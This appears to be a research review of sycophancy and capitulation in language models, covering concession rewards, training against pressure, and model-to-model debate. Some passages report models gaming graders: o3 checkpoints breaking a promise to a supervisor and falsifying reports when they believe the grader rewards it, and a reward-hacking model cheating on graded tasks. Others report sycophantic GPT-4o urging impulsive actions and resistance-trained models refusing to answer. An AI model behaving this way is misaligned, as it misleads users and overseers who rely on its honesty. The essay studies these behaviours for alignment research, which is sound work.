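Suppose a model concedes to 20% of unsound objections before training. The reward is 1 for conceding and 0 for defending, and β is 2. Then e^(β*r*) is about 7.39 for a concession and 1 for a defence. Its average, *Z*, is 0.2 × 7.39 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.28. The covariance between conceding and e^(β*r*) is 0.2 × 0.8 × (7.39 − 1) = 1.02. Dividing by *Z* gives 0.45, so training raises the concession rate by 45 percentage points, to about 65%.

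A quicker way to calculate the effect of a reward of this kind is to multiply the odds of conceding by e^β. The odds rise from 1 to 4, or 0.25, to 1.85, which is again a probability of 65%. Doubling the reward has the same effect as doubling β.

The starting rate matters a lot. The lowest and highest starting rates in the table are the rates at which Gemini 4 Argon and GLM-5.3-Flash rejected correct student work on the truss problems. They are illustrations, not measured concession rates.

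| Concedes to unsound objections before training | After training, β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | 4% | 11% | 47% |
| 20% | 40% | 65% | 93% |
| 50% | 73% | 88% | 98% |

If a model almost never gives in to bad objections, training has little of that behaviour to amplify. Shapira and colleagues make the same point about a model that is confident in its own knowledge whatever the user believes. But strong enough optimisation can make even a rare behaviour common, as the last column shows.

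The reward also increases concessions to sound objections, which is what the developer wanted. Suppose the model began by conceding to 60% of those. Their odds rise by the same factor of 7.39, and the rate reaches 92%. If half of all objections are sound, the model responded correctly to 70% of objections before training and to 63% afterwards. Overall it concedes about twice as often, up from 40% to 78%, but the share of its concessions that answer a sound objection falls from 75% to 59%. (This ignores concessions that go further than a sound objection supports.)

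The reward multiplies the odds of conceding to sound objections and to unsound ones by the same number, so the model concedes more often but gets no better at telling the two apart. A developer who tracked only the number of concessions would see a large improvement.

Shapira and colleagues assume exact optimisation and a reward model that has learned from unlimited data, and real training has neither. They studied agreement with users' false beliefs, so applying their theorem to concessions in a debate is an inference.

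### Where a preference for agreement comes from

Shapira and colleagues measure how much a reward model favours agreement by taking the average score of replies that agree with a user's false belief and subtracting the average score of replies that correct it. They call the difference the mean reward gap. If the gap is positive, weakly optimising the score makes the trained model more sycophantic. Stronger optimisation can do the same even when agreeing replies score lower on average, if a few of them score extremely high.

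The gap comes from human comparisons in which one reply agrees with the user and the other corrects the user. If the Bradley–Terry model fits people's choices, the gap is positive exactly when the average log-odds of choosing the agreeing reply are positive. That average can be negative even when people usually prefer agreement, because a few strong rejections of bad agreement can outweigh many mild preferences for it. Suppose people choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth because the reply is so bad. The log-odds are about +0.41 for each of the nine pairs and −4.60 for the tenth, so the average is slightly negative.

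Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favour agreement because it seems kinder or more supportive, even if they don't share the user's belief. They also suggest that raters who do share the belief may mistake agreement for accuracy. They conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies. This could be a problem for debates about ethics, where judges bring their own moral views. A judge who already sides with the objector may see a concession as good reasoning and a defence as stubbornness.

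Researchers tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken belief or an "Are you sure?" challenge to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with the reward models. Replies that endorsed the mistake averaged a higher score than corrections on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The figure was slightly higher for the "Are you sure?" challenge, the prompt type most similar to an opponent's objection.

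They then checked whether the gap predicts behaviour. A model wrote several replies to each prompt, and the reward model picked the highest-scoring one. As the number of replies grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the measured gap favoured agreement and fell on the others. This result is more convincing because the gap had been measured on a different model's replies.

So the reward favoured correction on most prompts. A concession bonus could change that, because when developers add rewards together, the average gaps between conceding and holding firm also add. If a reward model favours holding firm by 0.3 points on some prompt, a 0.5-point bonus for conceding makes the combined reward favour conceding by 0.2. The same reversal would happen on every prompt where the reward model favoured holding firm by less than the bonus.

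Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction, which subtracts a penalty λ from the score whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. They prove that it changes the result of ordinary training as little as possible while keeping sycophancy from rising above its original level. In the 20% example the required penalty is

λ = (1/β) × ln(7.39/1) = 1,

which cancels the reward for conceding exactly. The model would still concede to 20% of unsound objections, since the correction stops training from adding to a fault but doesn't remove the fault.

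The penalty applies only where the user's view is false, so someone has to know which views those are. The case of the promise to the dying friend has no verified answer, so the developer would have to decide in advance which objections fail, which the debate was supposed to help establish. Penalising every agreement would also suppress warranted concessions.

The correction also needs a reliable way to detect agreement. Shapira and colleagues warn that neutrality is hard to distinguish from soft endorsement, and that a model may learn to exploit a detector's errors. A detector that looked for phrases such as "You're right" would have misclassified OLMo-2's replies in Lee's experiment, where the model often apologised but kept its answer.

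They see some promise in replacing human ratings with explicit rules or oversight by other models, citing AI debate as an example. Debate would avoid inheriting raters' biases only if the judge didn't share them. A judge trained to predict human verdicts, as Irving and colleagues proposed, could bring the same preference back.

### Would the habit spread?

None of these works includes a direct test, which would reward a debater for conceding and then count how often it yielded to bad objections. The claim that these payoffs would make a trained debater yield is therefore an inference, and so is the claim that the behaviour would carry over from debates to ordinary conversation. The first inference has some indirect support. The critic that Kenton and colleagues trained learned from its reward to stop conceding, so a reward for concessions might plausibly have the opposite effect.

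The closest analogue is an experiment by Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded it only for correct answers. Each question came with a hint such as "Another person suggested D." In separate training runs, the hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time. They then gave the model 512 questions with wrong hints and measured how much more often it chose a wrong answer when the hint suggested it.

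When at least half of the training hints had been right, the model later followed almost every wrong hint. When 10% or 25% had been right, hints had almost no effect, just as after training without hints. The paper's example question has four options, so a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a random guess. The model seems to have learned to defer when deferring was more likely to be right than its own arithmetic, even though nobody had rewarded it for deferring.

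Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking, and explain it with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a feature of the model's replies that the reward doesn't target, such as agreement with a hint,

change in the feature after one training step = Cov(*w*, *g*),

where *w* is the new probability of a reply divided by its old probability. This has the same form as the theorem about RLHF, but it applies to each step of training and doesn't require an ideal solution. In the hint experiment, the changes it implied came within 0.033 of the measured ones on average. The equation accounts for a change between two saved versions of a model, and can't forecast the rest of the training.

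For a debater, this means the mix of objections in training matters as well as the reward. If most objections are sound, conceding without checking will usually be right, and a model may learn to do it even if it is rewarded only for right answers. A bonus for conceding would strengthen that tendency. A more capable debater that could check the objections would gain less from deferring, so results from a model with half a billion parameters may overstate the danger.

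A debater might also learn, more broadly, to do whatever it thinks the judge likes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of a training run that included no safety training. They trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, which taught one copy that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and taught another the reverse. Any difference in behaviour between the copies should then come from those beliefs.

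In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could finish its coding task only by using it. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 24% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The gap also widened in a second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports.

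The versions also sided with the grader more often as training went on when the disagreement was only about coding style, such as which quotation marks to use. The trend was clear on some coding tasks and mixed on others, including one that combined coding with a moral dilemma. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, which did not include debates.

A debater that behaved like the late version would concede when it believed the judge rewarded conceding and hold firm when it believed the judge preferred firmness. Its concessions would depend on the judge's perceived preference, even when the objection was sound. This differs from a habit of yielding to opponents, but a test would need more than one kind of judge to distinguish the two.

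Researchers are only beginning to measure what makes such traits spread. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, Apollo Research, December 3, 2026) presents a mathematical framework that aims to trace changes in how common a trait is to the training pressures that caused them. This would let researchers replace qualitative arguments about generalisation with measurements. A toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. If that holds for large models, a concession bonus used in only a small part of a varied training programme may still affect the model's behaviour elsewhere.

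Other evidence suggests that habits learned under grading can stay confined to graded tasks. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment at Anthropic in which Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find, which often rewarded cheating. The model cheated on other graded tasks, but it did no worse than the ordinary version on alignment tests unrelated to hacking or grading, and still refused, for example, to help with a terrorist plot. The researchers could get it to misbehave on those tests too, but only when the prompt mentioned grading and a grader was clearly visible.

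By analogy, a debater might capitulate in front of a judge and still stand up to an ordinary user. That would not help debate itself much, since a judged debate about ethics is an ethical question with a visible grader. Capitulation may also be more likely to carry over to conversations with ordinary users, because a user's pushback resembles an opponent's objection much more than a request for help with terrorism resembles a coding benchmark.

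Good behaviour can also generalise. OpenAI found that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved behaviour beyond the subjects used in training. Rewarding only warranted concessions might therefore do some good outside debates, but it would require a judge that could reliably recognise them.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model had begun validating users' doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together had weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

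A concession bonus would likewise be a sensible-looking addition to an existing reward, and it could also push the model toward sycophancy. The parallel is loose, though, because OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and fresher data. The ratings also came from the users the model was responding to, whereas a debate judge is not the opponent who raised the objection.

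Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy, and the company released the update anyway. Debate judges could similarly approve of each graceful concession they read while unwarranted concessions became more common, and developers might not notice the increase unless they measured it separately.

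## What happens when models are trained to accept correction, to resist pressure, or both?

If rewarding concessions makes a model capitulate, models trained to accept correction should already show signs of capitulation. Several groups have trained models this way, usually while trying to reduce sycophancy, and some then measured how often the models gave in to pressure.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct comparison. A model first answered a question on its own. The researchers measured its cave rate by having the user respond to right answers by naming a wrong one and asking "Are you sure?" They measured its correction rate by responding to wrong answers with a reference note supporting the right one. In a variant, the user presented the same note as a personal opinion.

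The researchers tested four small open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-8B. The questions came from TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions), PopQA (obscure people and things), EX-FEVER (claims to mark true or false) and AQuA (algebra word problems). The reference note was a worked solution for AQuA and a factual passage or explanation for the others.

Before any extra training, average cave rates, which measure how often a model gave way to a user who offered no evidence, ranged from 17% for Qwen3 to 74% for Llama-3.2. Average correction rates, which measure how often a model fixed an error after seeing a note with good evidence, ranged from 54% to 64%. Every model corrected fewer errors when the note was presented as the user's opinion, by 7 to 15 percentage points.

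Ma and colleagues then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the better reply in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. They trained one version of each model to keep right answers under pressure, another to correct wrong answers when given evidence, and a third to do both. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1 as changes in percentage points from the untrained model. The correction rates are for the plain reference note.

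| Test questions | Resist only: cave rate | Resist only: correction rate | Update only: cave rate | Update only: correction rate | Both: cave rate | Both: correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −26.6 | +0.1 | +20.7 | +7.8 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| PopQA | −41.9 | +9.6 | −26.4 | +11.5 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| EX-FEVER | −32.9 | −53.7 | +4.2 | −12.5 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| AQuA | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.7 | +15.0 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

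Training a model to resist pressure could also make it less likely to accept correction. On EX-FEVER, resistance training cut Llama-3.1's cave rate by 32.9 points, but the correction rate fell by 53.7 points with the plain note and by 48.9 when the user offered the note as an opinion. Across 16 combinations of model and dataset, it lowered the cave rate in 12, and in nine of those the model got worse at using at least one kind of note. It raised Qwen3's cave rate on all four datasets.

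### The closest test of a concession reward

Training a model only to update is the closest match here to rewarding a debater for conceding. The model learns to prefer giving up its answer when given a good reason, but gets no examples of holding firm. The test also favors this training because every reference note supported the right answer, whereas a judge who rewarded concessions in a real debate would sometimes reward bad ones.

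The cave rate rose in eight of the 16 combinations and fell in the rest. On PopQA, it fell by 26.4 points for Llama-3.1 but rose by 23.6 for Qwen3. Some of these changes may be noise. TruthfulQA's test set has only about 120 questions, and Llama-3.1 got fewer than half of them right, so the 20.7-point rise in its cave rate there amounts to roughly ten answers.

AQuA is the exception to the even split, since the cave rate rose there for all four models, by 5.6 to 12.9 points. Its notes were worked solutions, which resemble an opponent's argument more than a Wikipedia passage does. That resemblance may explain the increase and would be worth testing, but four models aren't enough to establish it.

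These results don't settle whether a concession reward would produce capitulation. Rewarding revisions didn't always make models yield more to pressure, but rewarding only correct revisions didn't reliably prevent it either. The experiment also didn't reward concessions to bad arguments, the case that should worry developers most. The models were small and the questions were factual. Lee found that the balance between caving and correcting can also depend on how long a reply the model may write.

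Training on both kinds of example lowered the cave rate and raised at least one of the two correction rates in 10 of the 16 combinations. But in seven of the 16, one measure improved while another got worse. On EX-FEVER, the training lowered Llama-3.1's cave rate by 26.4 points without the collapse in corrections. Qwen3 benefited least, probably because it rarely caved to begin with.

### Turning up the weight on updating

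In *Resist, Update, Reject*, Yang and Yeung (2026) varied how strongly training favoured updating, much as a developer might vary the size of a concession bonus. Their model, Qwen2.5-7B, chose between two answers based on clues, and a second source then asserted the opposite answer. The model was supposed to switch if the source was reliable, but keep its answer if the source was right only half the time or if the model faced social pressure with no testimony.

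The training examples taught the model to follow testimony and resist bare pressure, but they did not depend on whether the testimony was reliable. The table shows the share of cases in which the model responded correctly, for most of the weights tested.

| Weight on updating | Switched for a reliable source | Held against a coin-toss source | Held against bare pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67% | 52% | 16% |
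| 0 | 0% | 85% | 68% |
| 0.1 | 25% | 83% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 30% | 56% |
| 1 | 83% | 3% | 36% |
| 2 | 97% | 0% | 31% |

A small weight did little harm, but the model still ignored most reliable sources. At the largest weight, it followed nearly every reliable source and every worthless one. The untrained model told the two apart better than any trained version. This fits the theory that a reward that can't distinguish sound objections from unsound ones makes concessions to both more common. Resistance to bare pressure also fell as the weight rose, though it stayed above the untrained model's level.

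Yang and Yeung then make the training labels depend on the source's reliability. The model should switch answers exactly when the source's reliability exceeds its own confidence. Suppose the model is 70% sure of its answer and a source that is right 75% of the time disagrees. The odds on the model's answer start at 70 to 30, or 2.33, and the disagreement multiplies them by 25/75, which leaves 0.78. The other answer is now more likely, so the model should switch. If it had been 80% sure, the odds would have fallen from 4 to 1.33, and it should have kept its answer.

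After training on examples labelled by this rule, the model made the right decision 84% of the time on average, up from 64%. It also required a more reliable source when it was more confident. When trained only on the correct replies, without worse ones for comparison, it was right 50% of the time.

But the model had learned to trust what a source said about its own reliability. When an independent audit gave one reliability figure and the source claimed another, the trained model followed the audit only 25% of the time, compared with 46% for the untrained model. An opponent could easily exploit a debater with this habit by claiming an excellent track record.

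### Overcorrection

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had already found this trade-off in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, where they compared accept-only, resist-only and balanced training. They had two small models argue about trivia questions and let the conversations branch. A reply scored well if it gave the right answer or led to right answers later. They then used DPO to train models to prefer the higher-scoring replies.

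Training Llama-3.1-70B only to resist pressure cut the share of good corrections it accepted from 61.5% to 13.7%, and in some runs the model refused to answer questions at all. Training it both to resist pressure and to accept correction instead raised the share of good corrections it accepted to 68.7%. The share of right answers it kept when another speaker argued for a wrong one also rose, from 54.5% to 80.4%.

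Accept-only training made the 70B model much easier to mislead with an argument, raising the rate at which it adopted misinformation from 60.8% to 85.8%. But asking "Are you sure?" now lowered its accuracy by only 9.5 points, compared with 33 before training. A developer who tested a concession-trained debater only with "Are you sure?" might conclude that it had become better at resisting pressure, and miss that it had become easier to mislead with arguments.

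Challenges that propose an answer may affect different parts of a model than pushback without content does. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* found that one set of attention heads, the components that move information between words, carries a user's stated opinion, while another set suppresses the model's original answer after pushback without content. Accept-only training might strengthen a model's response to a proposed answer without making it more likely to drop its own answer when none is proposed, but nobody has tested that explanation on these models.

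Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined what made a smaller model with balanced training change its answer. The probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative predicted its decision about 96% of the time, and how confident either speaker sounded made no significant difference. That is encouraging for trivia, where the answer a model finds more plausible is often right. On a moral question, though, the objection may be challenging the model's sense of what is plausible.

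Other training against sycophancy has also made models resist correction. Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, tested models on 1,000 questions they had got wrong, with a user suggesting the right answer and adding "I am not sure". After fine-tuning on synthetic examples of disagreeing with mistaken users, three models accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of these corrections. The training had a modest benefit, raising the models' accuracy from about 7–12% to 20–24% when users stated a false belief in the question.

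The paper's own method, SMART, rewards a model both for reaching the right answer and for reasoning steps that make that answer more certain. Models trained with it accepted 64.8% to 79.6% of the corrections and did much better against false beliefs, with accuracy of 43% to 50%. Rewarding good reasoning therefore looks more promising than rewarding disagreement.

The acceptance figures need careful interpretation because Beigi and colleagues report none for models without any training or special prompting. Their "valid" corrections were also hesitant suggestions without reasons, so a model that rejected one was wrong about the answer but not necessarily unreasonable. In a debate about ethics, conceding to such a suggestion would usually be unwarranted, even if it turned out to be correct.

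### Do yielding and updating share a mechanism?

Ma and colleagues looked for the source of the trade-off inside their models. They estimated which neurons did most to move a model between the right and wrong answers, separately for pressure and for evidence. On TruthfulQA, 32 to 45 of the top 50 neurons were the same in both cases, depending on the model. They also compared the average change in internal activity caused by pressure with the change caused by evidence. The two changes had broadly similar directions for every model and dataset, with cosine similarities between 0.40 and 0.84 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated).

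Some of this overlap would probably appear anyway, because neurons that help the model choose between two answers could matter in both cases, whatever prompted the choice. Both changes also include the effect of receiving any second message, since the comparison was with a conversation that had no follow-up.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, because they altered models directly and measured the effects. They identified 1,000 weights, out of billions, that supported yielding to users in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and set them to zero. The models then yielded less, even on new questions and under new kinds of pressure, and their general abilities barely changed. But the models also accepted fewer correct suggestions from experts, reference works and software tools. As a control, the researchers removed similar weights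 at random, which left general performance largely unchanged.

The researchers then repeated the search using only examples of updating on reliable sources, and found about a third of the same 1,000 weights. Repeating the original search with fresh examples found 70% to 85% of them, so the two behaviours share many weights but are far from identical.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad conclude that factual sycophancy is ordinary belief updating that gives an unsupported claim too much weight. In their tests of four more capable models, a wrong suggestion from a credible outside source was more persuasive than one from the user. It made little difference whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer. A debater might therefore give in to an opponent that seemed to know the subject, even if it had no reason to please that opponent.

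They also found that models that resisted users tended to resist other sources too. On a mix of right and wrong suggestions, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the figures were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 may have been surer of its answers, which would be a good reason to keep them. But that can't explain why instructing a model to resist the user also made that same model less responsive to credible sources, which the instructions never mentioned.

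*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) offers evidence on the other side. It compared how several models internally represent agreement with false claims and agreement with true ones. The cosine similarity between the two was about 0.99 in the early layers but fell below 0.2 in the middle layers. Models therefore seem to represent the two kinds of agreement differently, and training could exploit that difference.

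Some interventions make models better at resisting pressure without making them less responsive to evidence. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) describes a method that has a model identify which words in its prompt are pressure and which are evidence, then shifts its attention from the pressure to the evidence. Compared with the strongest rival method, it reduced yielding to pressure by 18.8 points across five models. When a false claim and contrary evidence appeared together, the models also updated 5.5 points more often. Cruder adjustments can make models less likely to agree with true claims, and the size of this effect can depend on the prompt's wording. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), pushing a model's internal activity away from sycophancy reduced its agreement with well-established facts by 30% when the prompt was neutral, but by only 3% when it was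 casual.

The shared mechanism makes it risky to train a model only to concede or only to resist, but it doesn't rule out a more selective debater. Training one requires some way to tell the model which revisions were right.

### Where the labels come from

Ma, Stengel-Eskin, Beigi and their colleagues got their labels from answer keys, while Yang and Yeung used stated reliabilities and a formula. Moral questions have no answer key, stated reliabilities or formula, so methods that don't require a known right answer are especially interesting.

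In the Google DeepMind paper *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) had models answer a question without the user's opinion, then trained them to give the same answer when the opinion was included. This reduced sycophancy in Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the method works only if the developer has already decided that the opinion is irrelevant. If the added text were an opponent's objection, the same training would teach a debater to ignore it, however good it was.

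A more flexible approach gives separate rewards for resisting pressure and following evidence. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, gave models each question with two opposing sets of evidence, and added claims of authority supporting one side. The reward compared each reply with the model's reply to the same evidence without the pressure. A model could therefore score well by changing its view when the evidence changed, but not by deferring to authority.

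On questions of opinion, the average share of replies that kept the view the models gave without pressure rose from 94.2% to 96.6%, and the models also followed the evidence more closely. Moral sycophancy, which means siding with whichever party to a moral conflict is telling the story, did not improve. Mohsin and colleagues suggest that fixing it would require models to challenge the premises they are given, whereas their training taught them to resist claims of authority.

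Their reward doesn't require a correct answer, but someone must separate evidence from pressure in advance. For example, they treat a user's explanation of how a drug behaves in the body as evidence, and "As a doctor, you should agree with me" as pressure. The two are harder to separate in an argument about breaking a promise to a dying friend. "Think how betrayed your friend would feel" could be an emotional appeal, or it could identify the harm that makes breaking the promise wrong.

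Shapira, Cheng and Orgad argue that a revision should be judged by the support available when the model made it, rather than by whether the new answer proved correct. By that standard, a developer could label a moral concession as justified or not without first settling the moral question. They don't propose a general rule for how much support is enough, so the developer would still need a judge able to recognise a good reason.

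## Do AI debaters give in to each other?

In most of the experiments so far, a simulated user put pressure on the model. In a debate, the pressure comes from another model. Researchers use "debate" for two different set-ups. In cooperative debate, several models answer a question, read each other's answers and may revise their own, and the group usually decides by majority vote. In adversarial debate, the kind that Irving and colleagues proposed, each debater defends a side and a judge decides who won. Models often give up right answers in cooperative debate, but in adversarial debate they tend to become more confident of winning the longer they argue.

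### Cooperative debate

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, put GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B into ten different groups of three. The models answered a question, then read each other's reasoning and updated their answers over two rounds. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, all ten groups voted less accurately after the discussion than before it, by 0.8 to 8 percentage points. On MMLU, seven groups got worse, and the accuracy of a group of one Llama and two Mistrals fell from 40% to 28%. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, six groups improved, perhaps because a worked sum is easier to check.

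Models that changed their answers went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. They were most likely to drop a right answer when no other model in the group shared it. High starting accuracy can produce this imbalance, but it can't explain why three copies of Mistral fell from 34% to 24% on MMLU.

Wynn and colleagues also told the models they would earn a point for each correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. This did not significantly reduce changes from right to wrong answers, which in many cases became more frequent. The reward existed only in the prompt, though, and training the models with a real reward for correctness might work better.

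Some of these changes would have happened without any discussion. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, had five copies of GPT-4o answer exam questions, then asked each copy to answer again, both with and without seeing the others' answers. On questions where the copies disagreed, 37% of answers changed when the copy answered again without seeing the others' answers. Of the answers that stayed the same in that condition, 29% changed to another copy's answer when the model saw what the others had chosen, even without their reasoning.

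The copies switched answers 960 times. Of these switches, 349 corrected an error, 295 introduced one and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. Hao and colleagues adjusted for how many copies had backed the original answer. When at least one other copy had the right answer, a copy that was wrong adopted it about 33% of the time, while a copy that was right switched to a wrong answer about 24% of the time. GPT-4o could therefore tell good answers from bad ones to some extent. Even so, the group's vote was right 77.35% of the time after a full exchange of reasoning, the same as when each copy reconsidered alone.

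### Three ways to lose a right answer

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, separated conformity from two other causes of lost accuracy. They ran teams of ten copies of a small model for three rounds on GSM-Hard, which puts awkward numbers into school maths problems, and MMLU-Hard, a set of difficult questions on subjects such as college physics and formal logic. In a control condition, the copies revised their answers without seeing each other's.

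The table gives the results in percentages. The cave and correction rates describe how individual copies changed their answers during debate. The last column is the share of problems on which at least one copy had the right answer, minus the share on which the team's vote was right.

| Model and test | Accuracy, revising alone | Accuracy, debate | Adopted the most common answer | Cave rate | Correction rate | Right answers lost in the vote |
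|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 61.0 | 58.8 | 73.4 | 6.9 | 18.8 | 5.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 48.3 | 20.7 | 26.5 | 70.0 | 10.7 | 32.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 41.0 | 39.3 | 58.4 | 10.9 | 8.0 | 9.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 66.7 | 60.7 | 85.5 | 12.9 | 18.9 | 13.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Hard | 65.3 | 62.0 | 80.5 | 14.8 | 17.7 | 19.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Hard | 47.7 | 45.0 | 70.2 | 21.4 | 15.8 | 24.3 |

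Conformity is clearest in Qwen on MMLU-Hard, where copies of the model adopted the team's most common answer 85.5% of the time, even though they had been told that the other copies "may be wrong". The team would have done better without debating, although following a majority is often sensible. On GSM-Hard, seeing two other answers produced nearly as much conformity as seeing nine. A preliminary run with a larger Qwen model produced more conformity (95.4%).

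The second cause is what Bertalanič and Fortuna call contextual fragility, where a model reasons worse as its prompt fills up with other debaters' reasoning. On GSM-Hard, Ministral abandoned 70% of its right answers but rarely switched to the majority's answer, and the team agreed less after debating than after revising alone. Truncated replies may account for much of this. The GSM-Hard runs allowed only 350 tokens per reply, and under the same limit on MMLU-Hard, 82% of Ministral's answers were unusable. With a limit of 1,024 tokens on MMLU-Hard, its rate of adopting the most common answer rose from 19.5% to 80.5%.

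The third cause is the vote, which can discard a right answer that some members hold. Debate doesn't always make this loss worse. On GSM-Hard, the Qwen and Llama teams lost more right answers in the vote after revising alone (9.3 and 13.7 points) than after debating. Debate hurt these teams by leaving fewer problems on which any member had the right answer.

A round of debate between copies of Qwen would leave accuracy on MMLU-Hard almost unchanged. The copies fixed 18.9% of wrong answers and gave up 12.9% of right ones, but about 60% of the answers were right to begin with. Debate would therefore fix 0.4 × 18.9 = 7.6% of all answers and spoil 0.6 × 12.9 = 7.7%. The differences for Llama were too small to be statistically significant on either test.

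### Making debaters more or less agreeable

In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) varied the debaters' agreeableness with eight system prompts, ranging from a "troublemaker" willing to disagree to a "peacemaker" that puts harmony ahead of accuracy. They gave the prompts to Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B in different combinations and tested the models on questions from CommonsenseQA and MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

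Debates often went badly even without these prompts. When two copies of Llama disagreed on CommonsenseQA and one of them was right, they failed to agree on the right answer 86% of the time, including debates in which they kept disagreeing. When a judge chose between the two answers, it picked the wrong one in 41% of such cases, which is not much better than chance.

Agreeable debaters generally did worse, but the effect was modest. Accuracy for pairs of Qwen models on CommonsenseQA ranged from 82.0% to 83.9%, with two peacemakers scoring lowest. The largest gap between the best and worst combinations in any setting was 5.9 points. The best combinations usually included some agreeableness, although Qwen and Llama did best together on CommonsenseQA when both were troublemakers. Making the judge more or less agreeable made little difference. A judge can't side with both debaters when they disagree,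 so telling it to be agreeable may not affect its decision much.

Yao and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini rate how much each debater echoed the others without reasoning independently. On CommonsenseQA, these ratings correlated strongly (0.90) with how often debaters abandoned right answers. However, the two measures overlap, because a debater that never changes its answer is unlikely to get a high rating for echoing.

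Making models more resistant to switching may not help. Hao and colleagues tried discouraging switches regardless of which answer was right, which suppressed good and bad switches alike, with no detectable gain in accuracy. But a more selective method can reduce bad switches without reducing good ones. The method in *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) regulates the relationships between debaters as the group's answers change. With Qwen3-8B on TruthfulQA, it cut the rate at which a correct minority joined a wrong majority from 41.7% under ordinary debate to 18.3%, while the rate at which a wrong minority joined a correct majority rose from 79.3% to 86.7%.

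### Adversarial debate

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) staged 60 debates on policy motions between ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. Each debater gave three speeches and, after each one, privately bet from 0 to 100 on its chance of winning.

Only one side can win, so the two bets should add up to about 100. But debaters bet an average of 72.9 before seeing any of the other side's case, and 83.3 by the end. In 61.7% of debates, both sides finished at 75 or higher.

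A debater might reasonably expect to beat a weaker opponent, so Prasad and Nguyen also had models debate copies of themselves. Average confidence still rose from 64.1 to 75.2. When the prompt told the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, their confidence started at 50 and rose to 57.1.

College debaters are overconfident too. In earlier research that Prasad and Nguyen cite, the debaters put their own chances of winning at about 65% on average, though their estimates varied far more than the models' did.

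The bets measured the debaters' confidence in winning, not their refusal to concede. A debater could admit a weak point and still expect to win, or expect to win only because it thought the judge was easily impressed. The debaters also had no option to concede the motion. Still, a model that grows more confident after reading good objections is unlikely to admit, unprompted, that one of them succeeds.

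### Why the same model can do both

GPT-4o-mini had very different instructions in Wynn's groups than in Prasad and Nguyen's debates. In the groups, it was instructed to use the other models' reasoning "as additional advice" and give "an updated answer". Its debate prompt included the line "dropped arguments are considered conceded" and an outline for the rebuttal speech with sections headed "Why We Prevail" and "Why We Win". The model wrote out the case for its own victory before estimating how likely it was to win.

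Carro and colleagues, who also held debaters to their assigned sides, banned concessions. A debater that obeys such a ban can look stubborn even if it would otherwise have conceded.

Prasad and Nguyen found that different instructions reduced the problem. Debaters' confidence rose by only 3 points over the debate when they were asked to consider both why they would win and why their opponent could.

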